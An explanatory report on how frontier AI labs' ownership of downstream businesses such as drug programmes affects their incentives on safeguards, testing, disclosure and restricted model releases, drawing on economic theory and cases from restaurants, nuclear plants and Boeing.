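# How owning drug, finance or defence businesses changes a frontier AI lab's safety incentives

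## What it means for an AI lab to own the business that uses its model

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Labs normally earn money by charging others to use these models. Some now also own businesses that use them. Anthropic runs its own drug programmes, and Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Economists call this vertical integration and have studied it for most of a century, in industries such as shoes and insurance. How it affects a lab's willingness to test, restrict and disclose its models is a newer question, and there is little direct evidence on it.

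### How a lab earns money and what it controls

The papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list its shares illustrate how an AI lab ordinarily makes money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that first-half revenue came from metered usage and subscriptions, with none from advertising. Metered customers pay for each unit of text the model reads or writes. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, puts these usage-based sales at 80% of the total. The lab's own applications, such as the coding tool Claude Code, bring in money in the same two ways.

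A few buyers and resellers account for much of that income. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in the company, supply its computing power and compete with it. So a lab that owns no downstream business still has powerful customers to please.

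The lab, however, makes the safety decisions. It chooses which dangerous abilities to test a model for and how thoroughly to test for them. It sets safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests and running filters on top. It decides when and how widely to release the model, and can choose restricted access, offering the model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to approved users. It also decides what to publish about its tests, mostly in a system card, a document that describes a model's evaluations and safeguards and is usually published at release. Customers can ask for changes or stop using the model.

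### Four degrees of involvement in a sector

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, define vertical integration as "the combination of different stages of production under one company or group". A lab can integrate upstream, with suppliers of data and computing power, or downstream, with whoever turns the model into a product. Only the downstream direction matters here. A downstream business is one that uses a model to make something else, such as a medicine, a trade or a weapon system. A lab can involve itself in such a business to four degrees:

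1. Under a supply contract the lab sells access and takes a fee, as OpenAI does when IBM rents its models for clients who need a larger one. The buyer is an independent customer, a firm that the lab does not own.
2. In a partnership with a share of results, the lab's side also earns more if the product succeeds. Eli Lilly's 2024 agreement with Isomorphic Labs, which provides for milestone payments and royalties on medicines, works this way.
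3. In a joint venture the lab and other firms own a new company together, like the $1.5 billion venture that Anthropic was reportedly forming in 2026 with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and Hellman & Friedman to install AI in companies those investors own.
4. Under full ownership the lab runs the business itself and keeps what it earns, as with the Anthropic programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

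Press releases are a poor guide to where a deal sits on this scale. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes "deep research partnerships" with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, a phrase that could describe either a fee for access or a royalty. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and labelled provision, partnership, investment and ownership separately. IBM and OpenAI appear in their data under both provision and partnership. Their filtered network has 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links, but public documents omit private deals, and terms such as royalty clauses and vetoes tend to stay private.

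*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) shows that labs' move downstream is recent, or at least that it had drawn little attention. The paper profiled 25 leading companies, examined all 300 possible pairs among them, and listed about 80 mergers and acquisitions worth more than $100 million. Chip makers and the makers of their machines were integrating backward into their own supplies, while labs mostly had strategic partnerships with cloud companies, which Aguirre calls quasi-vertical integration. But the paper concentrated on computing power and sorted companies into lithography, chip fabrication, chip design, cloud and AI labs. It had no category for drug makers or hedge funds, so it cannot establish whether labs owned any.

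When a lab and a business that doesn't use its model share an owner, economists call this conglomerate diversification rather than vertical integration. SpaceX's ownership of the lab xAI is an example, so far as SpaceX's rockets fly without xAI's models. (Aguirre uses "conglomerate integration" more loosely, for large technology firms that buy start-ups with narrow AI applications.) The difference matters because an unrelated business gains nothing directly when the lab loosens a safeguard or withholds a model from rivals, though it can still change how much the group has to lose.

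The downstream firm can also own the lab, as the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns DeepSeek. In a partial example from Cen and colleagues' data, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML owns 11% of the French lab Mistral. When the downstream firm owns the lab outright, the person who settles conflicts between the two businesses probably spent their career in the downstream one.

### Why labs move downstream

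In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that the company would not compete with its customers. Vipra and Korinek took this as a sign of unease in the market. The unease was reasonable, since Anthropic's Claude Code now competes with Cursor, a coding application that ran largely on Anthropic's models and was one of its best customers.

The usual explanation for why AI labs move into these businesses is that competition limits what they can charge for access to their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes general-purpose models as commodity products, so similar in ability that no seller can charge much more than its rivals. Three companies held almost 90% of the enterprise market for these models at the end of 2025. The paper also cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that investors in AI infrastructure need AI products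 to bring in $650 billion a year to earn a 10% return. If selling access to models doesn't bring in that much, products built on the models will have to make up the difference.

Anthropic's accounts so far do not fit this explanation well. By Rijo's figures, its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. Prices may be falling, but a company whose margins had already collapsed would not report these results. Fear that margins will collapse later is a more plausible motive.

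That fear has some basis, because Anthropic's fixed costs are high. Fried reports $637 billion of computing commitments, with minimum payments due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, while many customers pay by usage and have made no commitment for next year. Franzen points to one equipment lease with about $125 billion of rent over five years. A business the lab owns is a steadier source of demand than a customer who can switch suppliers. This argument is stronger for finance than for drugs, because a trading desk can earn money the day it gets a better model, while a new medicine usually takes about a decade to reach patients, which is longer than the lease lasts.

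A lab may also want to own a business for what it can learn from it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes adapting a general model to a special task as joint work, in which the lab supplies the model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies the sector's data and expertise. A lab that wants the data and expertise for itself can join someone else's project or start its own. Anthropic has given this as a reason for doing both. The headline that some readers saw on Udinmwen (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, quotes the company on the need to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" to find the bottlenecks. Aguirre adds two motives that would apply in any young industry, which are the lack of settled ways to buy and sell such things and firms' wish to keep secrets. A lab may also decide that using its best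 model itself is worth more than selling it.

Finally, labs have stated missions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public benefit purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The filing also mentions potentially curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease, in a passage quoted in Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* treats this work as both a mission and a commercial opportunity. Outsiders have no good way to weigh one motive against the other, but the difference may matter less for safety than it seems. A lab that sincerely wants to cure a disease also has a reason to lift a safeguard that slows the research, and perhaps a stronger one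 than a lab that only wants the revenue.

### What ownership adds to a contract

A lab could pursue most of these aims without buying a business, by signing a contract that covers royalties, access to data and joint research. Why would it choose to own the business instead?

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. Inside a firm, a manager directs production by giving orders instead of leaving it to price movements, and a transaction moves inside the firm when organising it there is cheaper. A lab that would have to renegotiate with a drug company every time the research changed direction might prefer to employ the researchers.

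Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, thought this incomplete because people remain self-interested when they become employees, which leaves open what the purchase changes. Their answer is that no contract can cover every eventuality, and the owner of an asset holds the rights over it that the contract leaves out. They call these residual rights of control, and the rights listed in the contract specific rights. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then finds that another print run would be profitable. If the contract does not provide for one, the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

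An AI lab that buys a drug company gains the company's profits and control over its assets. The lab can then decide which diseases the scientists work on, which of them may use the model, what happens to the company's laboratory data, and whether to publish an awkward result. The purchase gives the lab no new power over the model's safeguards, because it already owned the model.

A hypothetical drug company's research on viral proteins keeps triggering an AI lab's biology safeguard. The company asks the lab to lift the safeguard for its staff, and their contract doesn't cover such requests. In invented figures, lifting it is worth $30 million to the drug programme and would cost the lab $10 million, including extra monitoring and the lab's own expected losses from misuse. At its standard rates, the lab would earn only $2 million from the additional usage. If the two firms negotiated a separate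 fee and split the $20 million joint gain equally, the drug company would pay the lab $20 million.

| How the lab serves the programme | Lab's gain from lifting the safeguard | Lab's cost | Lab's payoff from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer on the standard meter | $2m | $10m | +$8m |
| Customer with a negotiated fee | $20m | $10m | −$10m |
| Unit the lab owns | $30m | $10m | −$20m |

The last column shows the safety incentive, which is the change in the lab's own expected payoff from taking one more precaution. If the lab sells metered access to its model, it is better off refusing the request, but if it owns the business that uses the model, the same refusal costs it $20 million. The table excludes harm to outsiders that the lab never pays for.

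The middle row is the awkward one for anybody who thinks that ownership by itself loosens safeguards. Grossman and Hart assume that once an unforeseen question comes up, both sides know all the relevant facts and can renegotiate at no cost. They will then always reach the decision that is best for the two of them jointly, whoever owns what. The safeguard comes off in either case, and ownership only settles who pockets the gain. (It also affects what happens earlier: a drug company that expects to hand over part of the gain puts less effort into building its research around the lab's model.)

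The prediction that an owned unit gets the exceptions it asks for more often depends on real bargaining being harder than the theory assumes. The drug company would have to reveal what it is working on to a lab that may be a competitor. The lab cannot easily check whether the exception is worth $30 million, and granting one exception brings requests from every other customer. Labs also mostly charge by usage. Because of these frictions, many requests from independent customers will end in the first row, while an owned unit's request will not. This is an inference from the theory, and no one has yet measured it at an AI lab.

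Ownership may also make the exception safer, because the lab can decide which scientists get the unfiltered model, read their notebooks and stop a project that worries it. Grossman and Hart assume that any audit an owner can do of its own unit could also be done of a separate company, but they concede in a footnote that the right to audit is sometimes a residual right, which belongs to the owner. If so, the lab's $10 million cost might fall to $6 million once it owns the unit. The payoff from refusing the exception would then be even worse, but some of the danger would really be gone.

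Grossman and Hart also explain why integration has drawbacks. An owner cannot credibly promise to interfere only when it is useful, because residual rights are the powers that nobody listed in advance. The unit's manager knows this and may put in less effort. A lab that promises to keep its safety staff and its drug business out of each other's affairs has the same problem, because whoever runs the company can set the promise aside unless someone outside can enforce it. How well the theory holds in practice is less certain. Antràs, in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, reviews tests of it in international trade and calls them suggestive, and a multinational's choice between owning a parts supplier and hiring one is quite different from an AI lab's choice about a safeguard.

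### Comparing like with like

Ownership could change three of a lab's decisions. The first is release, or whether independent drug companies get the same model as the lab's own drug unit, on the same day and with the same safeguards. The second is disclosure, or what the lab reports about its evaluations, including those of models it keeps for internal use (within the company and the units it owns). The third is risk appetite, or how large a chance of serious harm the lab accepts before it delays or stops.

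In each case, an owner should be compared with a lab that sells to the same sector. In the example, the owner would gain $30 million from lifting the safeguard, which makes it look reckless next to a lab with no business in medicine, which would gain nothing. But a lab that sells to drug companies for negotiated fees would already gain $20 million, so ownership adds $10 million to the incentive. Compared with a lab that charges the standard metered rate, ownership adds $28 million. The terms of the contract therefore matter nearly as much as its existence, and a lab with a generous royalty may behave more like an owner than a seller.

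## Who pays when the model fails: ownership and the incentive to prevent harm

The safeguard in the earlier example protected the public from misuse, but other failures hurt the firm that uses the model. If a model misjudges how toxic a compound is, the drug company that trusted it may spend years on a medicine it can never sell. A lab that owns the drug company pays for that mistake, so it has a reason to prevent it. Economists call this internalisation, which means making the party that can prevent a harm bear its cost. It is the strongest argument that vertical integration makes AI safer.

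Suppose, using invented figures, that $5 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 million trial failure by 20 percentage points. That would save the drug company $20 million on average. If the lab pays for the testing and only sells the company access at its standard metered rate, it might keep $1 million in revenue it would otherwise lose, leaving it $4 million worse off. If it owns the company, it comes out $15 million ahead.

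For the argument to work in general, four things have to be true:

1. The lab can prevent the failure for less than the failure costs.
2. A lab that only sells access escapes most of that cost.
3. A lab that owns the business does not escape it.
4. The cost falls on the business and not on outsiders.

Labs train the models, so they can clearly prevent some failures, although a drug company often knows better which mistakes matter in its own work. The other three claims are more doubtful.

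### What a seller already loses

A lab that only sells access still has some reason to make its model safe, because customers will pay more for a safer one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how strong that reason is, using a game between one lab and several competing firms that rent its model. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The players move in this order:

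1. The lab decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains with the lab over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Only the firms suffer directly from accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. Each firm's cost of producing one unit is

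c = a + b/N^β

where N is the amount of useful safety data behind that firm's version of the model. The term a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the extra cost when nobody has added any safety data (N = 1), and β is how quickly more data brings the extra cost down. If β is 1, doubling N halves the avoidable cost.

N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the lab's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the lab's general data suits a particular firm's task less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the lab's examples add as much to N as 100 of the firm's. But unlike a firm's examples, which help only that firm, the lab's help every firm at once.

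The lab and each firm bargain over what the firm gains from using the model, taking the other firms' deals as given, and the lab receives a share φ. If φ is 0.5 and the fee is a flat subscription, a safety improvement worth $1 million to a customer earns the lab another $500,000. So a lab that sells its model bears about half the cost of the model's errors even if it never pays a fine. It still has a reason to underinvest because it pays for all of the safety data it collects but receives only half of the benefit.

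### Two firms, worked through

Suppose two firms charge subscription fees, with β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, and the similarity of their products, γ, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Under Tsoy's formulas, a $1 fall in one firm's unit cost raises its profit by about $1.07 for each unit it sells. It also lowers the rival's profit by about 27 cents for each of those units, so the two firms together gain only 80 cents.

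Competition makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Competing firms pursue the whole $1.07 gain, and the safety level they aim for grows with the square root of the gain. To maximise joint profit, they would count only $0.80 of it and choose √(0.80/1.07), or about 87%, of the competitive level.

This is excessive only from the industry's point of view. If customers' gains from lower prices and higher output are also counted, the best level is about 15% above what competition delivers. With two firms, competition falls short of that level however similar their products are. A merger that ended their rivalry would therefore leave customers worse off, at least where the firms do the safety work themselves.

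How much safety data the lab collects depends on whether the firms are still adding their own. If the lab collects so much that the firms add none, its total is about 76% of the amount that would maximise the three companies' joint profit, or about 73% with usage-based fees. If the firms are still adding data, the lab collects only 25% of that amount, but the firms make up the difference and the total level of safety is the same. The lab's shortfall then mostly wastes money, because each firm pays separately for work the lab could have done once for both.

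Tsoy is right to say only that the lab "may" underinvest. In the case where the firms add nothing, the lab underinvests only if its bargaining share is below 75%. Above that, it invests more than the joint optimum, because each firm pays partly for customers it hopes to take from the other and the lab captures enough of those payments to have a reason to overinvest.

### If the lab buys one of the firms

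The joint optimum in Tsoy's paper assumes that the lab and all the firms coordinate their investments and fees. A lab that buys one drug company, however, still faces the others as customers and competitors. The paper does not analyse this case, but its formulas can be extended to cover it.

Suppose the lab buys one of the two firms and bargains with the other as before, and neither firm adds its own safety data. The lab now keeps everything its own unit gains from a safer AI model. It also charges the other firm a fee that must cover the sales its unit loses to that firm plus half of the remaining gain. The figures below extend the economic model, and nobody has tested them on real companies.

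| Arrangement | Lab's gain when safety cuts unit costs by $1 (per unit each firm sells) | Lab's safety data, relative to the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to both firms | $1.07 | 76% |
| Owns one, sells to the other | $1.47 | 94% |
| Owns one, refuses to supply the other | $1.07 | 76% |
| All three companies coordinate | $1.60 | 100% |

On these numbers, ownership closes most of the gap as long as the lab keeps supplying the rival. If the lab stops, the improvement disappears, because it then receives all of one firm's gains instead of half of two firms' gains. The safety case for integration therefore depends partly on whether the lab keeps selling to its unit's competitors.

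These results assume that the firms are identical, that the model is never good enough to drive one of them out of business, and that accident costs are small relative to profits. The second assumption may not hold in drug discovery, where a company with a much better model could far outperform its rivals. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

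Another assumption, that the firms know how safe the model is when they negotiate the fee, may matter more. If a drug company cannot tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, it will not pay extra for the testing, and the seller's half share of the benefit falls towards zero. An owner can look at the test results itself. Ownership should therefore improve safety most where buyers find it hardest to judge, and add little where they can check it.

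### Harm to people outside both companies

None of this helps prevent harm that neither company pays for. If someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have dealt with the lab or the drug company. Buying the drug company does not make the lab pay those victims, and even if a court held the lab responsible, it could lose no more than it owns. Ownership gives a lab more reason to prevent errors that hurt its business, but as in the safeguard example, it also gives the lab more reason to accept misuse risks that do not hurt its business.

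Tsoy finds that the effect of making the lab liable depends on whether the liability is new. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the lab, the lab raises its fees to match and nobody's investment changes. This result assumes that the lab and each firm bargain over the firm's safety work as well as the fee. New liability, for harm that nobody was paying for, raises investment when training can remove most of the accidents. When it can't, the liability mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

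Counting harm to consumers in the welfare calculation usually makes more safety investment desirable. But a safer model also lowers the firms' costs, so they produce more. If much of the harm remains however well the lab trains the model, the extra output can do more damage than the training prevents.

A regulator could also set a minimum safety standard. In Tsoy's game this never reduces investment. A standard below the level firms already choose changes nothing, and a stricter one raises investment, though a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the model or the lab to leave the market. By Tsoy's account, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies one lab and one firm and finds that a weak rule can lower safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper's simpler, quadratic cost of safety and to its not modelling downstream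 competition and bargaining directly.

Rules can backfire like this because the two companies have different interests. For example, a lab may do less once it knows that its customer has to do more. Full ownership should remove that problem, since one company decides on both investments and pays for both. This is an argument for integration, but it is an inference from the two papers and applies only where a weak rule would otherwise have backfired.

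### The loss of a customer who can leave

An independent customer who finds a model unreliable can switch to another, but a unit owned by the lab may not have that choice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of integration when a rival model arrives later. In the first of two periods, a lab sets its licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools and rights it gives for adapting its model. A separate company, the deployer, then adapts the model for its users. In the second period, another lab offers a competing model, and the deployer can switch to it.

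When the lab and the deployer are separate companies, the lab's wish to keep its customer can hinder good adaptation. Published tools and documents help the deployer with the current model, but some also make a rival's model easier to adopt. Over part of the range that Xu and colleagues examine, the lab therefore withholds material and keeps its fee high.

In their integration benchmark, the combined firm charges itself no licence fee and chooses full openness, so it puts more effort into adapting the model and learns more from using it. But the firm must also use its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. When experience with one model makes later work on that model much easier, the gain outweighs the loss of choice, and joint profit, consumer surplus and welfare all rise. When experience helps less, integration can lower all three.

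Adaptation is broader than safety work, but it includes evaluating how a model behaves and learning where it fails. Xu and colleagues' result is still relevant to safety because the rival's model might make fewer mistakes. An independent drug company that found a rival supplier's model better at predicting toxicity could switch to it, or threaten to switch unless its current supplier improved. A lab could also let its own drug unit buy from a competitor, but that would advertise the competitor's model to every other drug company.

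### Company-owned and franchised restaurants

Evidence on these effects has to come from other industries, where ownership varied and safety records exist. Restaurant chains are a useful case because they run some branches themselves and license others to franchisees, who own their branches but trade under the chain's name. A dirty branch drives customers away from the whole chain. The chain's owner bears all of that loss, while a franchisee bears only the part at its own branch.

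*Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) uses 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100. Until January 1998, customers almost never saw the scores and inspectors could not issue fines, so reputation was the main reason to stay clean. Restaurants then began receiving a letter grade to display in the window.

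Before the grade cards, franchised branches scored about 0.7 points lower than comparable company-owned branches of the same chain. At Burger King, the raw gap was 4.9 points. Once customers could see the grades, the average gap became negligible, and Burger King's fell to 0.1. Jin and Leslie conclude that franchisees had been free-riding on the chain's reputation and could do so only because customers couldn't see how clean each branch was.

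This supports the internalisation argument, but the effect of ownership was small. The average score for all restaurants rose from 77 to 90 after the grade cards, many times the ownership gap, though changes in the scoring rules may explain some of the rise. The branches that changed hands before the cards fit the theory only partly. The 34 that went from franchisees to the chain improved from 79.6 to 80.9 on average, as expected, but the 20 that went from the chain to franchisees improved more, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of either kind tend to improve branches at first.

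A more recent study of 1,492 fast-food restaurants in the southeastern United States gives another reason not to rely too heavily on reputation. *Who Owns That Restaurant?*, in Food Manufacturing, reports that the researchers expected family-owned franchises to have fewer health violations, because families tend to guard their reputations, and were surprised to find that they had more.

The comparison fits an AI lab best when the public blames the lab for a business customer's failures. A company that advertises its chatbot as running on a well-known model benefits from the lab's name and bears little of the damage when the chatbot fails. Owning the company would give the lab control over that risk. If users don't know which lab's model a product uses, the lab and the company have little shared reputation to protect.

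### Nuclear plants after their utilities sold them

American nuclear power offers a test of the opposite change, in which ownership was broken up. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities whose prices the state regulated sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers that sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept.

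Safety improved by most measures. Hausman reports fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers, although such events are rare and the estimates are noisy. Output also rose. Hausman's explanation is that an independent producer loses a great deal of profit whenever an accident shuts its plant, while a regulated utility could pass many of its costs on to customers.

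The improvement itself may be an artefact. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) replicated the work on unplanned shutdowns, corrected several problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009, or with only the years before 2008. The safest reading is that selling the plants did no detectable harm to everyday safety.

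Price regulation also ended with the sales, so Hausman cannot separate the effect of new owners from the effect of new prices. Even so, the case is evidence against the simple claim that integrated companies are safer. If Hausman's explanation is right, safety depended on whether the operator lost money when something went wrong, and the integrated utilities were partly protected from such losses. A drug unit could be protected in the same way if its parent lab always covered its losses.

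Hausman gives two warnings that also apply to AI. The data cover minor events, which may or may not reflect the risk of a catastrophe. The proposed mechanism needs a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep earning while putting off repairs.

### Boeing buys back its fuselage supplier

Boeing recently bought a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, partly to improve safety. Spirit was built around the fuselage plant in Wichita, Kansas, that Boeing sold in 2005. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout* describes how both companies were responsible. Spirit delivered the fuselage with badly installed rivets. Workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, had to remove the plug to repair them, and Boeing failed to make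 sure that they put its bolts back.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed a door plug blowout on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. The board notes in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that nobody documented the work on the plug properly, so no quality inspector checked it. Boeing already owned the plant where this happened, and owning it did not prevent the mistake. The faulty fuselage that made the repair necessary came from a separately owned company.

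Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems in December 2025, for $4.7 billion according to Aviation News Online's *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems*. In its announcement, Boeing (2025) said the deal showed its commitment to aviation safety and airplane quality. A year later the results are mixed. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports in *波音737生产延迟威胁盈利 质量管控成最大瓶颈* (2026) that quality problems in Wichita persist. Boeing's plants near Seattle now refuse substandard fuselages, which has cut the plants' repair work by about 40% but slowed Wichita's output.

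A customer can refuse a bad fuselage without owning the supplier, so that 40% is weak evidence for ownership. The stronger evidence is that Boeing is now putting its quality programme into the Wichita plant itself and accepting the delay. KSL's *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production and free cash flow* (2026) reports that Boeing has put off its target of building 47 of its 737s a month until early 2027. But regulators had required some of the quality work, and we can't observe what Boeing would have done if its supplier had stayed independent.

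The US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, had a different concern about the purchase. Its complaint, quoted in Knobbe Martens' *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems with IP divestiture*, alleged that Boeing would gain the ability and incentive to deny Airbus parts or supply worse ones.

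## Release decisions: when withholding a model protects the public and when it protects the lab's own business

The Federal Trade Commission's complaint about Boeing described foreclosure, which means denying or degrading an input that a downstream rival needs. A lab that owns a drug company could do this to other drug companies by refusing them its best model, supplying it late or serving them more slowly. But a lab may also refuse a customer because the model is dangerous, and the two refusals can look the same from outside.

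### Why a lab would turn away a paying customer

Economists associated with the University of Chicago have argued since the 1950s that a monopolist usually gains nothing by refusing to supply firms that compete with its own business, because it can take the whole profit through the price it charges them. Suppose a service for designing clinical trials sells for $100,000 per trial and costs $30,000 to provide, apart from the AI model. If several firms compete to offer the service and only one lab has a suitable model, the lab can charge them $70,000 per trial for access, which is what it would earn by running the whole business itself. If one firm can do the non-AI work for $20,000, the lab can earn up to $80,000 by supplying that firm, so it would earn less by excluding it.

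This only works if the lab can charge $70,000. Under usage-based pricing, it charges the same rate for a trial design as for a school essay. If it negotiates a fee instead, it gets only part of the gain, as in Tsoy's bargaining model. If the lab earns $20,000 per trial from selling access, it gains another $50,000 each time a sale moves from a customer to its own unit.

A lab can also profit from excluding a customer that might later compete with it in making models. A coding company with many users, for example, could use its data and income to train its own model. The lab loses some fees by cutting the company off early, but may protect its own later sales of model access.

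Another exception arises when a lab can't convincingly promise a buyer exclusive access. A drug company would pay a very high price for a model that its competitors can't have, but it offers less because it knows the lab will be tempted to sell to them later. A lab that owns a drug company has less need to make such a promise, because selling to competitors would hurt its own drug business.

In each of these cases, exclusion works only if the customer can't get a comparable model elsewhere. A drug company that loses access to one of three similar models loses little. A lab should therefore be most tempted to exclude customers for business reasons when it is clearly ahead in some ability. Unfortunately, that is also when restricting access for safety makes most sense, since refusing to sell a dangerous ability does little good if another lab sells it to anyone.

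### Serving rivals worse

A lab can also keep its rivals as customers and give them slower answers, shorter inputs or fewer features. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models one lab that sells access to several application companies and runs an application of its own. The lab sets the access price and the quality of service for everyone, including itself. The other companies then decide whether to enter the market and how much effort to put into their products, and customers choose among the applications. The lab serves its own application better than its rivals' if

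α · m · S · [(1 − S) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the profit the lab's application gains when the difference in service widens slightly. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model (α), the lab's profit per sale (m), and the market shares of the lab's application (S) and of each rival (s). The right side is the access revenue the lab loses because worse service drives rivals away. The access price is p, ρ is the chance that a given rival enters the market, q is the quality of service it receives, and η is how strongly entry responds to quality. If η is 0.5, a 10% fall in quality removes about 5% of rivals.

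In a hypothetical case, a company that competes with the lab's own application also pays the lab $10 million a year for service. Slowing that service would shift customers worth $3 million in annual profit to the lab's application, but would create a 20% chance that the rival leaves, an average loss of $2 million in fees. The lab would gain $1 million on average. If the rival could switch labs easily and the chance of its leaving were 50%, the lab would lose $2 million on average. A lab with no application of its own would risk losing the fees in either case and gain nothing.

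A high access price protects rivals that use a lab's model from bad service, because the lab loses more when they leave. A regulator that forced the price down without checking quality could give the lab more reason to offer those rivals worse service.

Besanson's estimates of the difference in service at particular companies deserve less trust than the condition. The estimate for Google is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with Besanson's own inputs, including 20 rivals, the formula cannot produce a difference above about 0.08, whatever the market shares. The formula also omits the breadth of a company's integration, which Besanson says largely drives the ranking.

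Besanson expects almost no discrimination in favour of Anthropic's consumer chatbot, because the company earns far more by selling to businesses. Coding is riskier, since Claude Code competes with tools built on the same models, although as of April 2026 Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own tool. An auditor could check by sending identical requests through the lab's own product and through the access it sells to others, then comparing speed and errors over several months.

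Such an audit would have to rule out innocent causes. In early 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some guessed that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that this pattern would appear if a lab were exploiting customers who can no longer easily leave, or if it were simply short of computing capacity during a training run.

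### Keeping the stronger model back

Rivals can partly make up for slow service, but they can't make up for a model they aren't allowed to use. Besanson describes restricted access with two numbers:

- τ is the capability gap between the lab's strongest model and the best one it sells to everyone, as a fraction of the strongest model's score. If they score 80 and 60 on the same test, τ is 0.25.
- κ is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the stronger model.

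In the formal model, the lab's gain from foreclosure rises with τ when κ is above zero, and with κ when τ is above zero. The gain lasts until the lab releases its AI model, because competition among weaker AI models does not erode it. But the proof for κ includes the customers who move to the lab's own application and omits the fees that excluded companies would have paid. It therefore shows that the lab has a motive to exclude rivals, but not that excluding them is profitable overall.

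Besanson's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered in April 2026 to a limited set of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 for cybersecurity and κ at about 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which Besanson would want a regulator to look more closely.

These numbers illustrate the method and do not measure foreclosure. τ depends on which tests one chooses. The value of κ doesn't match Besanson's own count of about 12 partners among more than 300,000 business customers, which would put it above 0.9999. Correcting it would change the product only slightly. More fundamentally, κ treats every excluded customer alike, although excluding a bakery brings the lab no business and excluding its unit's main competitor may bring a lot. In a sector where the lab owns nothing, it gains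 no downstream sales however large τ and κ are.

According to an appendix to the paper, restricting a model is good for society when the expected damage to outsiders that it prevents exceeds what the excluded customers, and the people they would have served, lose by going without. If open access would cause $500 million of expected damage, a restriction that prevents 60% of it prevents $300 million. That is worthwhile if the losses from going without are $200 million. If another lab openly sells a similar model, the restriction might prevent only 10% of the damage, or $50 million, which is less than the $200 million lost.

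This calculation should not include the lab's motive, because a restriction that makes the lab richer can still be right, and a sincere one can do more harm than good.

### How to tell caution from self-interest

Suppose a new model is good at finding ways to break into power grids. A cautious lab would give it only to approved defenders, and so might a lab that wanted to sell grid security.

Owning a downstream business can lead a lab to make the safer decision for selfish reasons. Suppose a general release would earn the lab $50 million in fees and cost it $40 million in expected losses from misuse. A lab that only sells access would release the model, even if outsiders stood to lose $200 million. If the lab also owned a security business that would lose $25 million to better-equipped rivals, release would leave it $15 million worse off, so it would withhold the model. Outsiders would be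 safer, at least from other people's use of the model. Ownership therefore reduces the profit a lab gives up by being cautious, but it also gives the lab a reason to claim it is being cautious when it isn't.

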